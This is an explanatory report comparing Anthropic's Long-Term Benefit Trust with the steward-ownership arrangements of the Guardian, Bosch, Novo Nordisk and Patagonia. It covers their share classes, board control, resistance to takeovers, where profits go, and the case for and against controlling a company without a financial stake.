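# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compared with the steward-ownership of Patagonia, Novo Nordisk, Bosch and the Guardian

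## The five companies and the bodies that control them

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five trustees that elects most of the directors of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits. Anthropic created it in 2023 and described it as an experiment, but it follows an older model in which a trust, a foundation or a partnership holds the decisive votes in a company and uses them for a stated purpose. The Guardian newspaper in Britain has had an owner of this kind since 1936. The German engineering group Robert Bosch GmbH, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the American clothing company Patagonia also follow this model, though the arrangement differs at each of the five companies.

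### Splitting a share in two

A share in a company carries voting rights, which are the power to elect directors and decide other questions that come before shareholders, and economic rights, which are the claim on dividends and the proceeds of a sale. In the simplest company, both are proportional to the number of shares held, so an investor with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and receives a tenth of any dividend. But a company can also issue one class of shares with many votes and another with few, or give nearly all the votes to one holder and nearly all the dividends to another.

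Novo Nordisk's A shares carry ten votes each and its B shares carry one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. Novo Holdings, the investment company of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, owns all of the A shares and a few of the B shares. Its latest fact sheet puts its holding at 28.1% of the share capital and 77.3% of the votes, which implies that the A shares make up about 24% of the capital. Out of every 100 shares, then, the 24 A shares carry 240 votes and the 76 B shares carry 76. Novo Holdings has the 240 votes plus about four from its B shares, or 244 of the 316.

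Most companies that divide their shares into classes do it to keep founders in charge. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. These founders usually keep a large fortune in shares as well as the votes. Steward-ownership also divides shares into classes, but for a different purpose.

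### Steward-ownership and its legal forms

Purpose, a group of organisations that promotes steward ownership, says it coined the term in 2015 and defines it by two principles. The first, self-determination, is that control stays with people who have a connection to the company and its mission. Purpose adds elsewhere that nobody can inherit or buy this control; each steward passes it on in trust. The second, purpose-orientation, is that profits are a means to the company's mission. The company may reinvest them, give them away or use them to cover the cost of capital, but its owners may not take them for personal benefit. Cools and Bueken (2025) trace both principles to the Purpose Foundation and note that the literature cites them widely. They also stress that a steward-owned company needs a specific corporate and ownership structure that commits it to its purpose, not just good intentions.

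The definition's allowance for capital costs is loose. Outside investors expect a return, and Purpose's short statement sets no limit on it. How closely a company with many outside shareholders follows the second principle therefore depends on how much of their return is counted as a capital cost. This hardly matters at the Guardian, which has no outside shareholders, but it matters at Novo Nordisk and even more at Anthropic.

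Founders have used several legal forms to hold control in this way. One is the purpose trust, in which trustees hold property for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries, as in an ordinary trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Trust's design, describe it as a purpose trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and cite a Delaware statute that provides for such trusts.

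An industrial foundation, a form common in Denmark, is a foundation that owns or controls a business. Unlike a trust, it is a legal person with its own board, and it has no owners. Many writers call it an enterprise foundation. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, use that name when a nonprofit owns and controls a for-profit subsidiary.

A charitable company, by contrast, has the legal form of an ordinary company but commits itself to charitable purposes. A body's name is not a reliable guide to its legal form. The Scott Trust is a limited company, and so is the Robert Bosch Stiftung, although *Stiftung* is German for "foundation".

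### The four older arrangements

In 1936 John Russell Scott, the proprietor of the Guardian, then the Manchester Guardian, transferred his family's stake in the newspaper to a group of trustees. Guardian Media Group, the operating company, says the aim was to secure the paper's "financial and editorial independence" in perpetuity. But a trust that is not a charity has a finite life, so in October 2008 the trustees moved their shares in Guardian Media Group to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, and became its directors. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, reported that the trustees also wanted to remove the risk that a future change in inheritance tax law might threaten the paper's independence. The new company may not pay dividends, and if it winds up, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose.

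The Scott Trust is a limited company. Five of its directors hold its 1,000 shares equally, with no right to benefit from them, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). When one of them leaves the board, their shares pass immediately to another director. The accounts therefore list no ultimate controlling party. The company wholly owns Guardian Media Group, which publishes the newspaper, and a separate endowment company. It also has a subsidiary object, which is to promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, but only so far as this is consistent with its main object (The Scott Trust, 2025).

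Robert Bosch founded his workshop in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942. According to stewards.gr, his will outlined three possible ownership structures for the company, and his executors chose the one that separates votes from dividends. That structure has been fully in place since 1964. Robert Bosch Stiftung GmbH, a charitable company, owns 94% of the share capital and is funded by the dividends. Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a limited partnership, holds the votes. Bosch describes the partnership's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence and above all its financial independence.

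The Robert Bosch Stiftung once had votes to match its shares but gave them up. Its publication *The Bosch Constitution* attributes the transfer to the foundation's charitable status, which keeps it out of business activity. It also quotes Hans L. Merkle, who ran Bosch at the time, as saying in 1972 that the split between votes and shares lets the charity work for the common good without putting the company's business practices in question. At the Guardian, a single body holds both the votes and the money, and nobody sees a conflict in that.

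In December 2020 the Bosch family began to transfer its stake of about 7.4% to two nonprofit bodies, ERBO II GmbH and the Gänsheide-Stiftung. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) records that the family kept 0.001% of the shares and about 7% of the votes. Its share of the votes is some 7,000 times its share of the capital. By comparison, an A share at Novo Nordisk carries ten times the votes of a B share.

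The Novo Nordisk Foundation took its present form in 1989, when the Danish insulin makers Novo and Nordisk merged, along with the foundations that controlled them. It is the only industrial foundation among the five cases. Its two objectives, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, are to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of the companies in its group and to support scientific and humanitarian purposes. The Foundation acts through Novo Holdings, a limited company it wholly owns, and the Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares. It has also decided to keep at least 25.5% of the capital, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*, and now holds 28.1%. The B shares trade publicly in Copenhagen and, as depositary receipts, in New York.

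Yvon Chouinard, who founded Patagonia in 1973, considered selling the company or listing it on the stock market but disliked both options. A buyer might not keep the company's values or its staff, and he wrote of a listing, in a letter that Patagonia published, "What a disaster that would have been." On 14 September 2022, Patagonia announced in *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”* (2022) that the family had transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The family had transferred the other 98%, all nonvoting stock, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends what it receives on protecting nature and fighting the environmental crisis. Fortune (2022) valued that 98% at around $3 billion.

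The Holdfast Collective is a 501(c)(4) organization, not a charity in the narrow American sense, so it can advocate for political candidates as well as make grants, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*. According to the same article, the voting stock also has economic value. The Patagonia Purpose Trust therefore has a slight economic stake in the business, which matters for the comparison with Anthropic.

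### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance three things: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, with humanity's long-term good in view. (Patagonia's status as a certified B Corporation sounds similar but is a private certification.)

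Anthropic's founders thought a public benefit corporation too weak on its own. The company explained why when it announced the Trust in September 2023. AI may greatly harm or benefit people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain with it. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh those people's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so every means of holding them to account still favours the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes for directors but has no financial interest to protect.

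An earlier version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was part of the documents for Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. After two years of redesign, the company amended its charter and issued a special class of stock, Class T, to the Trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law with the same purpose as the company. Voting rights were not yet fully separated from financial rights, because the Class T shares carried a financial claim that Morley and colleagues described as "very small". A reverse split in September 2026 left the Trust with one Class T share, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Class T stock now has no economic rights.

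Hwang and Lund count Anthropic, along with the enterprise foundations, among modern examples of what they call nonprofit enterprise, because a self-perpetuating nonprofit board controls the business. The description fits how Anthropic is controlled, since the trustees choose their own successors, but it fits the company's ownership less well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns more than a quarter of Novo Nordisk, while the Trust owns one share that will never pay it anything.

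Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of nonvoting shares in a private sale at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. It was the largest stock-market debut on record, well above SpaceX's roughly $75 billion in June. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares in the public offering make up only about 6% of the company. The seven co-founders, with some 240 million shares each by Lichtenberg's account, together own about 9%.

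### Votes and economic rights compared

The figures for Bosch come from the brochure that Bosch (2026) issued this year, and those for Novo Nordisk from Novo Holdings' fact sheet.

| Company | Controlling body | Its share of votes | Its share of economic rights | Main holders of economic rights | Listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian Media Group | The Scott Trust Limited | 100% | 100% | The Scott Trust Limited | No |
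| Robert Bosch GmbH | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG | 93% | About 0% | Robert Bosch Stiftung (94%) | No |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through Novo Holdings | 77.3% | 28.1% | Other shareholders (71.9% together) | Yes, Copenhagen and New York |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% | Holdfast Collective (98%) | No |
| Anthropic | The Trust | Elects a majority of directors; no general vote | None | Founders, employees, business partners and other investors | Yes, Nasdaq |

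The Trust's share in Anthropic elects most of the board, while a different share, held by the co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Because no single percentage describes the Trust's power, Anthropic's entry under votes does not give one. Each of the older controlling bodies has a majority of the votes in the ordinary sense.

The next column shows that control without a financial interest is at least sixty years old, so it is not Anthropic's innovation. The Industrietreuhand's share of Bosch's capital is too small to appear in the company's rounded figures, and Bosch has worked that way since 1964. The Patagonia Purpose Trust holds 2% of Patagonia. This leaves the question of what is new at Anthropic.

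## How each body controls its company's board

Shareholders usually elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the business. A controlling body that wants to change what a company does normally has to act through the board, and its power depends on how many directors it elects and what else it can vote on.

### The Guardian and Patagonia

The Scott Trust has the most direct control of the five bodies. As the only shareholder of Guardian Media Group, it appoints the company's board, which oversees the commercial management. It also appoints the editor of the Guardian, who answers to it for the journalism. In 2015 Katharine Viner won a staff ballot on the candidates, and the Scott Trust then appointed her. By tradition, its main instruction to a new editor is to carry on the paper "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore". At the other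 four companies, the controlling body leaves the choice of top executive to the board.

The Patagonia Purpose Trust holds all of Patagonia's voting shares, so it chooses the whole board and must approve any change to the company's charter. According to the company's 2022 announcement, the Chouinard family guides the trust and selects its leadership. Family members also stayed on Patagonia's board. The trust therefore restrains the founders very little for now, though it will matter more once the family no longer runs it.

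### Bosch

Control at Bosch involves an extra step because large German companies have two boards. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers, and the board of management runs the business. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of a company this size, so shareholders elect ten of Bosch's twenty members. The chair has a casting vote if the two halves deadlock, and the law lets the shareholders' side choose the chair if the full board cannot agree on one.

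The Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand casts about 93% of the votes when shareholders elect their ten members of Bosch's supervisory board. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charity funded by Bosch's dividends, has no vote. The Industrietreuhand's partners tend to know the business from the inside. Franz Fehrenbach, for instance, ran Bosch until 2012, then chaired its supervisory board and was a managing partner of the Industrietreuhand.

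Of the older arrangements, Bosch's is the closest to Anthropic's, because the partnership that votes, the Industrietreuhand, has no significant financial interest in the company. But the Industrietreuhand also decides nearly every other matter put to Bosch's shareholders, a broader power than Anthropic's Trust has.

### Novo Nordisk and the board dispute of 2025

Novo Nordisk's shareholders elect most of its directors to one-year terms, and employees elect the rest. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's A shares give it enough votes to fill all the shareholder-elected seats without any other investor's support. For years it used this power quietly, and most of the shareholder-elected directors, including the chair, were independent of the Foundation.

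That changed in 2025. Novo Nordisk had grown enormously on its diabetes and obesity drugs, Ozempic and Wegovy, but it was losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had more than halved in a year. On 16 May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down, formally by agreement with the board. It also announced that Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, would join the board as an observer. In August Mike Doustdar, who had led the company's international business, became chief executive.

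The Foundation and the board then disagreed about how much to change the board's membership. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed to add some new skills while keeping most of the existing directors. The Foundation wanted a much larger change, and quickly. On 21 October the company announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors would leave. Of the eight directors whom shareholders had elected, only Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, remained. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair at an extraordinary meeting on 14 November.

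Investors objected that Sørensen would now chair both the Foundation and the company it controls, and that the directors best placed to speak for the other shareholders had gone. Sørensen replied that the old board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing, and said he expected to hold the post for only two or three years. The Foundation controlled 77.3% of the votes, so the objection could not have changed the result. The company did not recover quickly under the new board, and in February 2026 it forecast that its sales would fall that year.

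The episode shows how fast a controlling body with enough votes can act. Within six months Novo Nordisk had a new chief executive and a largely new board. The Foundation stepped in because it thought the business was doing badly, not to defend a charitable purpose against a greedy management. As the largest single owner, it also had a great deal of money at stake, and it is hard to say whether a body without such a stake would have acted as quickly.

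### Anthropic's two special shares

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, the Trust could elect one of five directors. Its share was to rise as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026, but that one of the four carries an additional approval requirement. The Trust may therefore be able to choose only three directors on its own.

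The Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove the directors in these seats but gives it no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anthropic created another share, Class F, for the listing and issued it to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the other three directors. The founders can therefore fill those three seats and pass or defeat an ordinary shareholder resolution even if every other voter disagrees. New issues of stock do not dilute the 50.1%.

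If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock that the public can buy. If the Class A votes split 60 to 40 on a resolution, so do the Class F votes, and the Class A majority wins. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at their company, whereas the Class T share has no expiry date.

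Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that the Trust will do so only once enough of them have left. This looks right about day-to-day management, and the founders could also overrule the Trust with the employees' help. But it understates the power of a board majority, because four of the seven directors can dismiss the chief executive and the founders' general vote gives them no direct way to stop it.

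### Who sits on Anthropic's board

The Trust has filled its board seats slowly. In 2024 it appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, in February 2026. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced the fourth, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Kreps resigned in May.

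*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), uses the company's charter to describe the board shortly before the listing. Liddell's place in the table is inferred from the other seats, which were all accounted for, because the announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust.

| Who elected the seat before the listing | Directors on 7 October 2026 | Who elects it since the listing |
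| --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | General vote, normally decided by the Class F share |
| Preferred shareholders, mostly investors | Yasmin Razavi | General vote, normally decided by the Class F share |

Before the listing, outside investors had their own director (last row). The general vote now decides that seat, so the listing increased the founders' control of the board without taking a seat from the Trust.

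The vacancy left the board with three directors from the Trust's side and three from the other. Under the charter then in force, loops reports, the chief executive could break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei therefore had the deciding vote whenever the board divided along those lines. The Trust had held the right to a majority since February, but its directors were a majority only from mid-April until Kreps left in May. The Trust could have ended the even split by appointing someone, but nearly five months after the resignation it still had not. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members", a total that includes empty seats.

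All this arithmetic assumes that directors side with whoever elected them, and they have no duty to.

### What the Trust cannot do

Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but the check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company's leaders and choose directors, but the company does not need their approval to train a model or change what Claude will refuse to do.

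The trustees also cannot tell the directors they elect how to vote. Under Delaware law, directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, no matter which stockholder elected them, and directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance the three interests the law names. A director the Trust elects is therefore not its agent. If Hastings thought a product was safe to release and all the trustees disagreed, he would have to use his own judgment. The trustees could replace him, but his replacement would owe the same duties.

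Replacing directors is too slow to stop a decision that is made quickly. The charter before the listing partly addressed this by requiring Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain actions. One example, according to loops, is the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, and loops suggests that the purpose of the notice is to let the Trust act through its directors in time. It is still unsettled who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

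The board can still claim final authority because it can dismiss the managers who make the decision, but the legal power to dismiss people is not always enough. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The staff revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. At Novo Nordisk, by contrast, the directors who resisted the Foundation left. The Trust has not had a public fight of either kind. Anthropic's staff and investors, like OpenAI's in 2023, own a great deal of stock and would have reason to take sides.

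### The complaint of public shareholders

A month before the listing, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that, according to critics, the founders' votes and the Trust together leave public shareholders little say over Anthropic's strategy. According to Lichtenberg, the company acknowledges in the filing that Class A holders' votes will usually not affect the outcome of a resolution or the election of a director. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which means it does not need the majority of independent directors that the exchange otherwise requires.

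Anthropic defends the co-founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Investors also knew the terms before they bought. This is a fair answer to anyone who feels cheated, but it does not help a shareholder who later thinks the company is making a mistake.

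The complaint also applies to Novo Nordisk, where investors holding most of the capital could not save a single independent director. Listed companies under steward-ownership will always face it, because the arrangement exists to keep control from depending on who owns the shares. At Anthropic, though, founders hold much of the control that the public lacks, and steward-ownership does not obviously justify their part because they also own large personal stakes. The Class F share pays them nothing, but it protects their influence over the company.

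### An offer to buy the company

Suppose an outsider offers a very high price for each of the five companies.

An offer to buy the Guardian would go to a single owner, the Scott Trust. The trust can refuse, and has a strong reason to, because its purpose is to secure the newspaper in perpetuity. It has sold other assets, including the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. It approved that sale to Tortoise Media, a much younger company, in December 2024, although journalists had gone on strike for two days against the deal.

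A bidder that bought all of the Holdfast Collective's nonvoting stock, which is 98% of Patagonia, still could not elect a single director. Only the Patagonia Purpose Trust can transfer control of the company. Similarly, a buyer of the Robert Bosch Stiftung's entire stake would own 94% of Bosch's capital but have no votes. The Industrietreuhand, whose task is to keep Bosch independent, could refuse to give up its votes.

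Novo Nordisk is the only one of the older four whose shares outsiders can buy on an exchange. A bidder who bought every share that Novo Holdings does not own would have 71.9% of the capital but only 22.7% of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can refuse to sell the rest, and its articles forbid it to sell the A shares.

At Patagonia, Novo Nordisk, Bosch and the Guardian, one body can stop a sale by itself. Anthropic has two bodies that can do so, each at a different step. A buyer would normally propose a merger, which Delaware law requires the board and then the stockholders to approve. Directors elected by the Trust could stop it at the first step if all four of their seats were filled and all four opposed it. They would also have stronger legal grounds for refusing than the directors of an ordinary company, who must generally seek the best price once they decide to sell control. As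 directors of a public benefit corporation, they could weigh a high price against the risk that the buyer would handle AI less responsibly.

If the board approved the merger, the founders could still defeat it at the second step with their 50.1%, even if the trustees wanted the sale. They could also pass it over the objections of every public shareholder. The Trust could neither defeat nor pass it at that step, because the Class T share has no vote there.

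The bidder could bypass the board and offer to buy Class A shares directly from their holders, but even all of those shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four seats. The charter in force before the listing also entitled the Trust to advance notice if a majority of the shares was about to change hands.

The Trust is less able to block a sale while one of its board seats is empty. The board would then have three directors on each side, and under the tie-breaking rule that loops describes, a chief executive who favoured the sale and had no conflict of interest in it could break the tie against the Trust's directors. To prevent this, the trustees would have to fill the vacancy before the board voted. If the founders' share had lapsed by then, the Class A holders would decide the second step. Many of them would presumably take the money, leaving the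 Trust's directors as the only people who could refuse.

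## Where the profits go, and what it means to control without a stake

The Trust would receive no money if Anthropic were taken over at a high price, because the Class T share has no claim on the proceeds, and it would receive nothing from a dividend either. The older controlling bodies range from the Scott Trust, which receives everything its company distributes, to Bosch's Industrietreuhand, which receives almost nothing.

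### Following 100 units of profit

Suppose each company distributes 100 units of profit to its shareholders. The table shows who would receive them.

| Company | Recipients of the 100 units | Controlling body's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian Media Group | The Scott Trust Limited, 100 | 100 |
| Robert Bosch GmbH | Robert Bosch Stiftung, 94; other holders, mainly nonprofit, 6 | Almost 0 |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Holdings, 28.1; other shareholders, 71.9 | 28.1 |
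| Patagonia | Holdfast Collective, 98; Patagonia Purpose Trust, up to 2 | Up to 2 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6; Google, 13.4; the seven co-founders, 12.6; everyone else, about 59 | 0 |

The Scott Trust is not allowed to pay dividends, so all of the Guardian's 100 units would stay with the trust for its journalistic purpose. In practice, the newspaper usually spends more than it earns, and the trust's endowment of about £1.3 billion covers the difference. Guardian Media Group reported an operating cash outflow of £36.5 million for the year to March 2024, a little under 3% of the endowment.

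Of every 100 units of profit Bosch distributes, the Stiftung would receive 94 and the Bosch family a thousandth of one unit. The total is fairly small because the company keeps most of its profit. Bosch has annual sales of around €90 billion, but the Stiftung has spent only some €2 billion to €3 billion on charitable work since 1964. The Industrietreuhand, which casts nearly all the votes on how much to distribute, has no financial reason to want a larger dividend.

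Novo Nordisk paid dividends of roughly 50 billion Danish kroner for 2024, of which about 14 billion would have gone to Novo Holdings. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner in grants that year. The other shareholders received more than twice as much as Novo Holdings and could use the money as they liked.

Patagonia's 98 units would go to the Holdfast Collective, which depends on these dividends for funding. When the Chouinards gave up the company in 2022, Patagonia expected to pay about $100 million a year, depending on how the business did. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Holdfast and its related nonprofits had distributed $71 million since the transfer. The Patagonia Purpose Trust has a claim on the other two units. But the company promised that all the profit it did not reinvest would go to protecting the planet, so it is unclear whether the trust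 would keep its two units or pass them on.

### Anthropic's shareholders

The percentages for Anthropic come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which republished an investment commentator's figures. They appear to count only issued shares, which are the ones that would receive a dividend. The founders' portion is closer to 9% if the total also includes options and other stock not yet issued. "Everyone else" covers employees, earlier investors and the public. The shares in the public offering would receive about 8.5 units.

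Anthropic is unlikely to pay out the 100 units soon. Mowshowitz titles one section of his commentary on the prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends". By his count, the company had $131 billion on hand in October but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. For now, shareholders can gain only by selling shares at a higher price.

Two classes of stock carry economic rights: Class A, which is publicly traded, and Class N. Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but generally no votes, and it belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. It usually becomes Class A when a holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would gain votes, though the Class F share would still outweigh them.

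Amazon's stake could also grow. It still holds notes, a form of loan, that it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.8% and shrink everyone else's.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, eight days before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic announced a fund that gives part of the company's equity to public causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. One possible use is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company promised that the fund would not use its Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving, whereas the Holdfast Collective can support political candidates.

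Anthropic gave the fund 846.8 million Class N shares, or 5% of the company counting options and other unissued stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued them at about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. That is about 25 times Fortune's 2022 valuation of Holdfast's stake in Patagonia.

The fund can receive up to another 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. Starting from the offering price of $83, the first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. According to passages of the prospectus quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their ten-day average must also be above it. Anthropic's board may then issue the additional shares, but it does not have to.

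The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it wanted the freedom to give in different ways. Until the board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund pays out, and the fund may sell its shares or give them away. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has promised more detail in the coming months but has set no timetable for distributions.

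A dividend on the fund's shares would therefore go from Anthropic to a company that Anthropic owns, and the public would benefit only once the fund gave something away. At Patagonia and Bosch, the money leaves the company when it pays the dividend. Patagonia's board can decide to pay Holdfast less next year, but it cannot spend what Holdfast already has, and Bosch's managers have no right to the Stiftung's money. Anthropic's board, by contrast, controls both the company and the fund. If Anthropic became insolvent, its creditors could presumably claim its interest in the fund, though the shares would be worth very little by then.

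The fund also gives the Trust some indirect influence over a $74 billion holding, because the board controls the fund and directors the Trust chose could have the deciding say. But the trustees cannot instruct those directors, and the board may later hand the decisions to somebody else.

### The co-founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offering price, according to Canelakes. If all seven kept their word, about ten of the founders' 12.6 units would go to charity.

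The pledges are not legally binding, and the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the recipients, amounts or timing. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so the lack of large gifts so far is little evidence of whether they will keep their pledges. The Chouinards, by contrast, had already transferred their shares when Patagonia announced its new ownership.

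The Chouinards also gave up the votes attached to their stock, although they still guide the trust that holds those votes. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, each have one vote in the company that holds the Class F share. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could therefore give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a share-donation programme, in which the company matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one and pledges from newer staff one to one. The company says that the fund, the founders' pledges and this programme will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. That is not far below the 28.1% of Novo Nordisk that the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns. But much of Anthropic's 20% depends on its seven founders keeping their pledges, whereas the Foundation cannot sell its A shares.

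### The case for having no stake

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Suppose that delaying a dangerous model would cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth. At the offering price, the founders' shares were worth about $139 billion and Amazon's about $161 billion, so the delay would cost the founders roughly $14 billion and Amazon roughly $16 billion, but it would cost the Trust nothing. Trustees who thought the delay was right would have no financial reason to change their minds, or to replace a director who voted for it.

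This temptation remains even when the stake is charitable. A foundation that spends its dividends on medical research can do more research when profits are higher, and its board may sincerely believe that a risk is worth taking for the sake of patients. The founders' pledges create the same temptation, since a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the money for the causes the founders intend to support by about $11 billion.

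The same is true of the Public Benefit Fund, and here it weakens the Trust's design. If the share price stayed above $124.50 for long enough, the board could give the fund new shares worth very roughly $45 billion. The trustees have no stake, but the directors they elect control this fund, which gains when the price rises. A director elected for caring about the public good would then have a public-spirited reason to want a higher share price.

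### The case against

People with no financial stake in a company lose no money when they neglect it. If Anthropic fell behind its competitors because its directors were complacent or the trustees were too timid to act, investors would lose a fortune and the trustees would lose some reputation. The Trust left a seat empty for nearly five months in 2026, which may be an example of such neglect, though the Trust may also have been looking for the right person. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which had more than a quarter of the company's value at stake, replaced most of a board in about the same time.

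The Trust also has no dividends to pay for its own lawyers or AI experts. Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a cost far greater than the benefit to the Trust. Because the Trust depends on money from the company it supervises, it is in a weaker position than the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a large income and its own investment company.

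Investors, by contrast, have very large sums at risk. Amazon's and Google's stakes together were worth about $308 billion at the offering price. Neither has ordinary votes, but both are large enough suppliers to influence the company without a board seat. They rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with those models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

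How serious the problem is depends on what a stake does for a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors do not personally own its Novo Nordisk shares or receive the dividends. But the stake gives them a budget to protect, staff to pay and grant recipients who would notice if the money stopped. Anthropic's trustees have neither this institutional pressure nor a personal financial interest.

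### Bosch and Patagonia as tests

The Industrietreuhand is the best available test of control without a stake. In the six decades it has controlled Bosch, the company has stayed independent and grown into one of the world's largest industrial groups. This suggests that a controlling body can take its job seriously without sharing in the profits. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, who come from outside the company, the Industrietreuhand's partners tend to be Bosch veterans, such as Franz Fehrenbach, who have a strong personal attachment to Bosch.

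Bosch's record on preventing harm to the public is less reassuring. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined the company €90 million for negligent supervision because it had supplied engine-control devices whose software carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. The Industrietreuhand had no financial interest in those sales, but it did not prevent them. A large stake would probably not have helped, since Volkswagen, whose controlling family had billions at risk, behaved far worse. A disinterested controlling body is probably of little use if it does not know what the engineers are doing.

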